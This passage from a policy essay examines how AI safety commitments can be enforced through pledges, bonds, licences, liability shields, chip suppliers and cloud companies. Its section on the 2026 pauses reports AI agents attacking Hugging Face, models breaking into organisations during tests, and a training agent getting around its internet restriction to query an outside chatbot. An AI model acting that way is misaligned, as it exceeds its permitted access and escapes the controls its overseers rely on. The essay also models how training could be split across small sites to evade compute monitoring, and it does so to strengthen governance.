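Ending the agreement forever over one breach is also harsh when the breach might be an accident. A more forgiving strategy, tit-for-tat, punishes a breach for one period and then cooperates again, but this milder punishment deters less. In the textbook's example, a firm that keeps the promise while its rival breaks it earns 0, and tit-for-tat prevents a single breach only if the discount factor is at least 0.67. With T = 20, the gain from a breach is so large that one period of punishment can't prevent it at any discount factor.

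### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

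Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member defended the more flexible approach as better than binding the company in advance.

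Kaplan's argument fits the theory well. A promise made by one firm alone isn't an agreement, so its rivals have no reason to hold back. If they race ahead, the firm that keeps its word earns 0 in every period in the textbook's example, while one that joins the race earns 1. The firm therefore does better by breaking its promise, however patient it is. That makes the withdrawal understandable, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the pledge was worth something only if it would hold when they raced ahead.

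Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now regard any safety pledge by a laboratory as worthless, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Calling every pledge worthless goes a little too far, because the new policy still provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic also reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. But Anthropic can rewrite these promises too, and its list of versions shows three further revisions of the policy by 26 May.

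### The pauses of summer and autumn

Anthropic and OpenAI then both paused work, though no pledge forced them to. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

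In September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters later reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

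These pauses are evidence that developers sometimes give up an advantage, since pausing cost them real money and OpenAI apparently gave up a product launch. But nearly all the pauses followed an embarrassing incident, when carrying on would have been expensive anyway because of possible lawsuits, new legislation and worried customers. L was unusually high in those months. The companies also chose what to pause, for how long and what would count as ready, and a pause in general release needn't stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November pause, that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and the pauses of 2026 show only that they are sometimes willing.

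### The White House Accord

A joint promise should be stronger than a unilateral one, because each firm can make its own restraint depend on the others'. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. It asks each company for four layers of control:

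1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and no standard way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards later. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure"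 (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

The accord lacks most of what makes an agreement self-enforcing in Telser's sense. Its terms are so broad that a signatory would struggle to prove that a rival had broken them. It also doesn't limit training, so no signatory gives up an advantage that it would want to recover if another cheated. The accord may be more useful as a draft of a future law. It says that writing its steps into law may eventually make sense, and that every company training and deploying frontier models should follow them.

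A stronger joint promise, such as an agreement to slow down together, raises an antitrust problem. Telser applied his theory to sellers deciding whether to collude, and rivals who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel. Some AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so they can agree on limits to development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and this exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some suspicion is reasonable, but without an exemption or a law, the companies can't safely make the agreements most likely to hold.

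### When a public promise becomes a legal duty

American consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise some force, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's test, which Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out, a company's statement, omission or action is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it matters to the consumer's decision.

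Suppose a developer's website says that an outside body tests every model before release, and people subscribe partly for that reason. If the developer then skips the test, the FTC could sue it for misleading customers, even though no law required the test.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order requiring the company to keep its word, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its broken privacy promises. It agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, but not until 2019.

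Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories of the accord about lawsuits from private parties as well as the FTC. It adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company's departure from its commitment misled investors in a way that mattered to them. The accord could also affect companies that never signed it, because customers may copy its terms into contracts and a court may treat those terms as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

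This route has limits. The law punishes deception, and a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, deceives nobody about what it will do next. A promise about internal research may not matter to anyone buying a chatbot subscription. Vague promises also carry less legal risk than precise ones. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is good advice for clients, but it will probably lead to fewer promises with numbers or dates.

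Enforcement also depends on the administration. The FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, but it has cut back other AI enforcement. In its July 2025 AI plan, the government also told the commission to seek changes to existing orders that unduly burden innovation, so an order like Facebook's might not last long enough to lead to a fine.

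### Forfeitable bonds

A forfeitable bond is money that a firm deposits in advance and loses if an agreed body finds a specified breach. In the compliance condition, this deposit replaces the sanction.

Suppose a breach would gain a developer $2 billion, and a developer that commits it has a one-in-two chance of losing its bond. Leaving aside any other losses, the bond must be at least 2/0.5, or $4 billion. If the developer could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, the deposit costs it $320 million a year. The required bond grows quickly as detection gets worse:

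| Chance of losing the bond after a breach | Bond needed for a $2 billion gain | Yearly cost at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $2.2 billion | $178 million |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $320 million |
| 0.25 | $8 billion | $640 million |
| 0.1 | $20 billion | $1.6 billion |

A bond has two advantages over a fine of the same size. Someone else already holds the money, so the developer can't turn out to be unable to pay. Appeals also don't reduce the deterrent much, since the developer goes without the money in the meantime.

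The disadvantage is that this bond costs even an honest developer $320 million a year, whereas a fine costs only firms that break the rule. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.5% of the total, which seems tolerable for a rule that matters. If the deposit is held in government securities paying 4%, the net cost falls by half.

A developer could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. The surety pays the regulator after a breach and then recovers the money from the developer, so it has good reason to vet the developer beforehand. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the surety, and few financial companies would want to guarantee $4 billion for one developer.

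A forfeited bond no longer deters anything, so the rules must require the developer to replace it before continuing. The amount also needs regular revision, because the gain from a breach grows with the company.

### Licences that lapse

A regulator that wants to revoke a permanent licence has to act, and the developer can fight the decision. If the licence lasts only a year, the developer has to show that it has followed the rules, or the licence expires and it must stop the licensed activity. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act ends after 45 days unless the Commerce Secretary takes further steps, so inaction frees the developer. Some proposals would have the chips hold the licence.

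An expiring licence can deter as strongly as the bond without requiring a deposit. If a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit from licensed activities, a lapse of about five months costs it $4 billion, as much as the bond. An honest developer pays only for the paperwork and the inspection.

American administrative law weakens this design. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a company applies for renewal on time, its old licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency reaches a final decision. The rule protects businesses from slow officials, but it would also let a developer under suspicion keep training for as long as the agency took to decide. Congress would have to write an exception into the licensing law.

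Regulators may also hesitate to refuse renewal if that would shut down software that hospitals use. If serving models, training them and using them internally each required a separate licence, a regulator could refuse only the training licence. It would have less reason to hesitate because customers would not be affected immediately, though unlicensed training would be harder to detect than unlicensed serving.

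### Liability protection

A developer can also lose a legal benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. They would still be subject to other laws, such as those on civil rights. Several certifying bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

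Suppose certification costs a developer $150 million and protects it from misuse claims that would otherwise average $600 million a year, so it joins. If a breach then carries a 50% chance of losing that protection for two years, the expected loss is $600 million, enough to deter any breach worth less than that. The regulator doesn't need to prosecute anyone, because injured people can enforce the rules by suing once the developer loses its certificate.

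If the protection ends only when someone discovers the breach, the developer keeps it for the whole time it was cheating. A better rule would remove the protection from the date of the breach, so that hiding the breach for longer would expose the developer to more claims.

The judgment-proof problem limits the value of this protection, because a developer that could never pay for a $500 billion catastrophe gains little from immunity against most of that bill. The protection is most valuable for ordinary, frequent misuse, which is not the main target of frontier rules. Victims would also lose the right to sue a certified developer, even when its model helped someone defraud them.

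### Chips, contracts and funding

Frontier developers constantly need more chips, and a government can make further supply depend on compliance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run. Similarly, he would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The condition is strong because, he writes, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

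A licence condition takes effect before a breach. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare chip licensing to tax withholding. They propose backing it with fines and the seizure of illicit chips for violators who evade it.

A developer refused new chips can keep using its old ones, so this sanction works slowly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that compute for frontier training doubles about every six months. A developer that began with just enough compute for the frontier and received no more for a year would have about a quarter of what it needed. That is a severe penalty for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but it might not matter to one that needs only three more months with the chips it has. Belfield also accepts that his approach would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread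 across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

Government contracts give less leverage because they are small. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, NDTV reports. That is about one day's revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. Arnold & Porter still expects procurement terms to spread the accord's commitments among suppliers, and a small AI company that depends on public contracts would take such terms seriously.

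Whoever controls a conditional benefit chooses the condition, so a government can also use a contract to weaken safeguards. In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models or risk losing its contract. Defence officials also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. NDTV's account does not show that this pressure caused Anthropic to drop the pledge.

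Private lenders could be more effective, because frontier developers borrow and spend enormous sums. A loan agreement can require the borrower to keep a safety certificate and to repay at once if it loses it. The lender can enforce this without a prosecutor, and a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments couldn't easily repay early. But a lender wants repayment more than safety and may waive the condition when enforcing it would bankrupt the borrower, so the regulator would need the power to veto a waiver.

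### What acid rain and mining teach

The US Acid Rain Program is the best example of a penalty that needs almost no prosecution. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Each station had to hold one allowance for every ton it emitted, and it could buy and sell allowances. An operator that emitted more than its allowances covered automatically owed $2,000 for each excess ton, a figure that rose with inflation, and the government did not have to demand the money. The operator also had to give up one allowance for each excess ton the following year, so paying the penalty did not exempt it from the limit.

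In the programme's early years, an allowance often cost about $150. An operator 1,000 tons over its limit owed $2 million and also had to surrender allowances worth $150,000, when complying would have cost only $150,000. Breaking the rule cost about 14 times as much as following it, and compliance was close to 100%.

The penalty worked because every large station had monitors that continuously measured its emissions, which let Congress make the penalty a matter of calculation instead of legal argument. When data were missing, the government filled the gap with deliberately high figures, and raised them further the more often the monitor failed, so an operator gained nothing by letting it break.

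AI regulators could copy this last rule fairly easily. If a developer's logs had a gap, the law could presume that it had used a suspended model throughout. The rest of the scheme would suit a limit on computing power, since a developer that exceeded its quota could lose the same amount, plus a penalty, the next year. But most AI duties can't be measured in units, so there would be no automatic way to calculate, for example, how inadequate a safety assessment was.

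A 1977 federal law requires a coal company to post a reclamation bond before it starts digging, large enough for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't. The regulator returns the money in stages as the company restores the land, but keeps part of it for at least five years after replanting in case the plants die. Likewise, an AI developer's bond should probably outlast the model, because some breaches are discovered only years later.

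In practice bonds have often proved too small. The state-regulated Summitville gold mine in Colorado leaked cyanide and acidic, metal-laden water into a nearby river system. Its owner went bankrupt in December 1992, leaving a bond of about $5 million for a clean-up that has cost more than $150 million, mostly at public expense. Regulators had sized the bond for a mine that ran roughly to plan, but the cost came from a failure the plan didn't include.

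Some coal states also let financially strong companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without depositing anything. When coal prices fell, several of the strongest companies failed within about a year. Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015 with $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the total. Arch Coal and Peabody Energy failed soon afterwards, but they replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, so the public avoided the worst losses.

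A regulator should refuse large AI developers the same privilege. They would surely ask for it, arguing that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can be trusted to pay, but the event that triggered the bond might wipe out much of that value across the whole industry at once. The bond would also be harder to size than a mining bond, because an engineer can measure the hole a mine leaves.

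### Objections

The most common objection to pledges, bonds and conditional licences is that they protect the largest companies from competition. A $4 billion bond would be a minor burden for Anthropic, but a new laboratory with $500 million in funding could not afford it. Smaller developers already feel shut out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading AI companies in August 2026 to discuss rules for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the rules private.

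A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the bond as a share of a developer's spending on AI. This would not remove it, because a small developer may gain more from a breach, relative to its size, than a large one, and a laboratory about to run out of money has very little to lose. The fairest compromise is probably to exempt firms with too little computing power for a frontier model and accept that the rest will need wealthy backers, as they already do.

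A second objection is that whoever declares a breach can be wrong, biased or under political pressure. In Telser's agreements, each party judges for itself and can do no more than end the agreement, but a bond requires someone with the power to take $4 billion. If an honest developer has a 2% chance each year of wrongly losing the bond, that costs it another $80 million a year on average. The agency that decides shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from finding breaches.

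Developers would also sue to stop a forfeiture, which could bring back the delays that the bond was meant to avoid. Clear triggers would help most, such as a missed report, a skipped test or a gap in the logs. These are matters of fact, so a bond could be forfeited within days. A panel of experts could decide harder questions, such as whether a safeguard was adequate, within a fixed time while the money stayed frozen. However, the breaches that are easiest to establish are also the least important, so a scheme that relied on them alone would be easy to run but would miss much of the danger.

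Optional schemes also tend to attract the wrong firms. Certification costs careful developers little, so they join, but a reckless developer would have to change a great deal, so it stays out and keeps selling its models. In the licensing model in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, where the licence is compulsory, non-compliant firms stay out of the market altogether. Ball acknowledges that his voluntary system would compete with the status quo. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, misuse claims might average $100 million a year, and a developer would not spend $150 million on certification to avoid them.

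A legislature can penalize developers that decline certification, for instance by holding them strictly liable for misuse or limiting their access to new chips. If the penalties are severe enough, the scheme is optional only in name, and it would be more honest to require certification by law.

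## Enforcing rules through cloud companies and chip sellers

When a developer refuses to obey an order, a regulator can turn to the developer's suppliers. Frontier models run on chips that a few firms make, often in data centres that another firm operates, and some of these suppliers can stop the developer's work without its cooperation. Governments already enforce rules through airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some away, and through banks, which must identify customers, keep records and block illicit transfers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for cloud companies that serve frontier developers.

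Enforcement through cloud companies works best when the developer rents its computing power from a company that would lose little by cutting it off. But several of the largest developers own their data centres, and others rent from their own shareholders.

### What a cloud company can see and do

Heim and colleagues give cloud companies four roles. The companies can secure a model by guarding the building and the network, and they can record which customer used which machines and when. They can also verify what customers tell them, starting with who the customers are, and enforce a rule by limiting or ending a customer's access. Cloud companies already do much of this to bill accurately and lock out customers who don't pay. Security is the weakest of the four roles, since Heim and colleagues think it would probably stop an opportunistic thief but not a well-funded team of experts.

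Billing records alone reveal a good deal about training. A cloud company can estimate how much computation a customer could have done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days if the customer used 34% of the chips' peak speed. Very few customers rent that many chips, so a cloud company could identify them from its invoices.

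The estimate is an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have divided the chips among many small jobs. The company can check this by measuring how hard the chips are working and how much data passes between them, without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think these measurements would probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, though this would be harder if the customer tried to disguise the work.

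A cloud company can't tell which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, unless it reads the customer's code and data. It could therefore help enforce a limit on computing power much more easily than the many duties in frontier AI laws that concern tests and reports.

### From an order to a suspended account

Suppose a developer keeps training a model after a regulator has ordered it to stop, and the law lets the regulator direct cloud companies to act. The order might be carried out in six steps:

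1. The regulator sends the order to every cloud company that rents the developer large numbers of chips. The order names the developer, its subsidiaries and the activity that must stop.
2. Each cloud company searches its customer records for accounts that belong to those firms, including any they opened through resellers.
3. It uses billing and network data to find the machines that are doing large-scale training.
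4. It preserves the logs and stored files.
5. It disables the developer's access and stops the machines.
6. It tells the regulator what it stopped and when, and refuses new accounts from the developer until the regulator lifts the order.

Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, and they can suspend even a large customer's. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next night over violent posts. Parler went offline soon after the deadline, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the account. Parler found another host and returned about five weeks later. A frontier developer would have a much harder time finding another host, because few companies have tens of thousands of advanced chips to spare.

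Suspending an account, however, stops everything the customer runs on it. Heim and colleagues rate suspension as highly feasible, but say that a cloud company can't yet cut off one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a developer trains a forbidden model and serves hospitals from the same account, the regulator has to either accept the disruption to the hospitals or trust the developer to stop the training.

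A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring large developers to keep training, internal use and public services in separate accounts. The cloud company could then close the training account and leave the others open. It would still have to check that the developer didn't move the forbidden work into one of the open accounts. Training would probably be easy to spot there, but internal use of a banned model looks much like any other inference.

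Cloud companies can also reduce the number of chips a customer may use, or refuse to rent more than a certain number until the customer shows that it has notified the government. The second measure is especially useful because the developer must prove compliance before it can begin training.

### Which supplier could stop what

Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale. There are more cloud companies, but only a few can rent out enough chips in one place for frontier training.

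| Supplier | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and chip-making machines | Deliveries of new chips | All work on chips already installed |
| Cloud companies | Training, serving and internal use on the machines they rent out | Work on the developer's own machines or at another cloud company |
| Power companies | Everything at one site | Work at other sites, and at sites with their own generators |

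A chip seller can therefore stop a developer from expanding, but can't shut down a data centre that is already running. Even withholding spare parts would take years to have much effect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training on 16,384 chips, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, even if every failure destroyed a chip, a data centre that received no replacements would still have more than 80% of its chips after a year.

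Refusing to sell new chips is therefore too slow when a model has to be stopped within a week. Only the data centre's operator can act that quickly without disrupting other customers.

Cutting off the electricity is a last resort, for the reasons given earlier, and it is becoming less reliable. Elon Musk's AI company installed its own gas turbines at its Memphis data centre because the local grid could not supply enough power in time, so a regulator would have to stop the turbines as well as cut the grid supply.

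### When the supplier is also the developer or its investor

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, largely on chips it helped to design. Because Google is both Gemini's developer and its cloud company, an order to the cloud company would go to the developer itself. Nvidia couldn't do much to stop Google either, because it doesn't supply Google's own chips. TSMC could refuse to manufacture more of those chips, but that would only limit future growth in Google's computing capacity.

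Developers don't publish consistent figures for how much of their computing power they rent and how much they own. The broad pattern is still fairly clear:

- Google and Meta own very large data centres, and Musk's company built its own in Memphis.
- Anthropic relies heavily on other companies' data centres. The compute agreements of up to $517 billion mentioned earlier give some idea of the scale.
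- OpenAI has also relied mainly on other companies. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

Some cloud companies aren't independent of the developers that rent from them, because they also own stakes in those developers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and court filings showed that Google owned about 14% of the company in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that such partnerships required developers to spend a large share of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The investor therefore profits from the developer's growth as both a shareholder and a cloud provider.

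It can take a much larger penalty to make a cloud company enforce a suspension if it owns shares in the developer. In an invented example, a cloud company owns 10% of a developer worth $900 billion and makes $8 billion a year in profit from renting it chips. A regulator orders the cloud company to stop renting the developer chips for three months, which would reduce the developer's value by 20%. Obeying would cost the cloud company $18 billion on its shares and $2 billion in rental profit. If it expected a 50% chance of a penalty for disobeying, and no other losses, the penalty would have to be at least $40 billion to make disobeying as costly as obeying. Without the shares, the penalty would have to be only $4 billion, or less if the company could rent the chips to someone else.

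A large cloud company would probably obey a direct, public order, because everyone would see it refuse and it has government contracts and thousands of other customers to protect. Ownership is more worrying when the company is supposed to detect and report something itself. A regulator can hardly prove that a cloud company should have recognised a suspicious training run, so p is low and the company has an incentive not to look closely. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a developer and its supplier have close ties.

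The bias can also work against the developer. Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the June order even though it was an investor in Anthropic. Google rents chips to Anthropic but also competes with it, so Google might benefit from a suspension. The regulator should therefore decide when to cut off a frontier developer, leaving the cloud company little discretion.

For suppliers with close ties to developers, Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and, eventually, rules that guarantee the suppliers some independence. Regulators could make a cloud company's operating licence or its supply of new chips depend on following these rules. They could also use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

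The same duties have to cover companies that provide computing power to themselves. Otherwise, strict rules for cloud companies would give every developer a reason to build its own data centres. Extending the duties to Google or Meta formally closes this loophole, but these companies would still be reporting on themselves. An outside monitor with access to the site's power and network data would be better, though it could only report a breach, and the company's own staff would still have to shut down the machines.

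### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States is already trying to control computing power through its suppliers, although it is targeting Chinese companies rather than American developers. Export rules had stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent the chips elsewhere. Companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to serve these customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

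The Commerce Department wants to close this route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre abroad will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

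The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it processes. This equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low for a rule about frontier models. The estimate by Heim and colleagues implies that 750 chips would need well over a decade to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, 80 times as long as 60,000 chips. The rule will therefore affect many businesses that are far from the frontier, although 750 chips are enough to run a capable model for many users.

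The rule gives exporters a strong reason to find out who a data centre's end users are, rather than simply ordering data centres to report them to Washington. An exporter has to get records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is sensible, because an exporter can no longer protect itself by failing to ask. The Acid Rain Program treated missing emissions data similarly.

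Other provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it covers a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or provide models for a restricted company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator also needs a licence if, after the chips are sold, it starts providing restricted companies with more than the limit, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that share their work as a single system count together.

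Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau can stop an operator from expanding by blocking its next shipment, and it can pursue penalties, but it cannot switch off the chips already running in Malaysia. Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, wherever the computing power goes. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved companies.

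The rule applies to exports and to changes of use abroad, so it doesn't restrict an American developer that trains models in the United States. But Congress could apply the same method domestically by making chip sellers and cloud companies responsible for what they should have known about a frontier customer.

### Training spread across many small sites

Controls on suppliers depend on someone noticing large concentrations of chips. A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run across many small sites, each below the size that regulators monitor. Newer training methods make this more practical because the sites don't have to exchange results after every step. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled how far a well-funded developer could get with this approach.

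Rahman deliberately chose difficult conditions. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the limit in the strictest proposal he found, and only an ordinary internet connection. The authorities are actively looking for hidden training, and the developer has up to 740 days. That time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

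A run that lasts longer than T would do worse than a shorter one that started later with better technology and more money. At today's growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that an international agreement has slowed progress sharply.

He then reduces the raw computation figure for two reasons. Some work is wasted because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Each site also has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than it would like on far more data than that model needs. The last column of the table shows how much computation a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

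| Threshold, in operations | Source of the threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed international agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The developer can cross all three thresholds, but the return falls quickly. For $3.8 billion, it gets a model equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better training methods would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but it would still be well behind the frontier. A developer with six months instead of two years would need at least four times as many chips.

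These figures are uncertain, especially the largest. The biggest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman bases his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel and extrapolates them to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumes the developer has enough fresh training data, which would be hard to find at this scale. On the other hand, he usually assumes performance gets worse beyond the tested range, and the methods are still improving.

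He argues that compute governance can still work if it does more than look for large data centres. He recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary financial investigation. He would also make small sites register if their chips have a lot of memory, since existing and proposed thresholds count only speed. This rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. He rejects limits on internet speed as too burdensome and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little.

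The result is most worrying at the lower thresholds, where a group that no regulator has heard of might spend $31 million. A well-known frontier developer would have to buy, install and maintain chips at thousands of secret sites, and any of the people involved could report it. Misreporting what its visible data centres were doing would probably be easier. For cloud companies, the more immediate risk is a customer that splits its work among several providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share limited information about large customers, and measure how fast each customer uses computing power as well as how much it uses in total.

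### Legal limits on cutting off a customer

The US government has no general power to make a cloud company drop a domestic developer. According to Heim and colleagues, who examined the law as it stood in 2024, emergency economic powers let the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Defense Production Act let the government demand information from companies. Neither gave officials a clear way to stop an American company's training run. President Biden's order on AI, which relied on both powers, ended in January 2025.

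The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap, because its emergency orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helped a developer break them. Without such a law, a regulator could only ask a cloud company to enforce its own terms of service, as Amazon did with Parler.

Officials also have to be careful how they ask. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York regulator would have violated the First Amendment if, as the NRA alleged, she had coerced insurers and banks into cutting ties with the group because of its views. A developer that had criticised the government could make a similar argument if officials privately urged its cloud company to suspend it. A formal order with published grounds would be much easier to defend.

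Even the November rule may go beyond the bureau's powers. The June order raised the same doubt about whether export law covers cloud services, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau itself supported the bill on remote access, which Congress still hasn't passed. The bureau now also claims that an October 2023 rule already barred some of these rentals. National Law Review is openly sceptical because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

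A good statute would protect a cloud company from being sued by the developer it serves when the company follows an order in good faith. But that protection would leave the company with little reason to question a bad order, so the developer should receive the order at the same time as the company and be able to challenge it in court within days.

American orders also have limited reach abroad. A US cloud company may have to obey conflicting laws in the countries where it has data centres, and customers can move to suppliers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want an international body to coordinate the rules, like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards.

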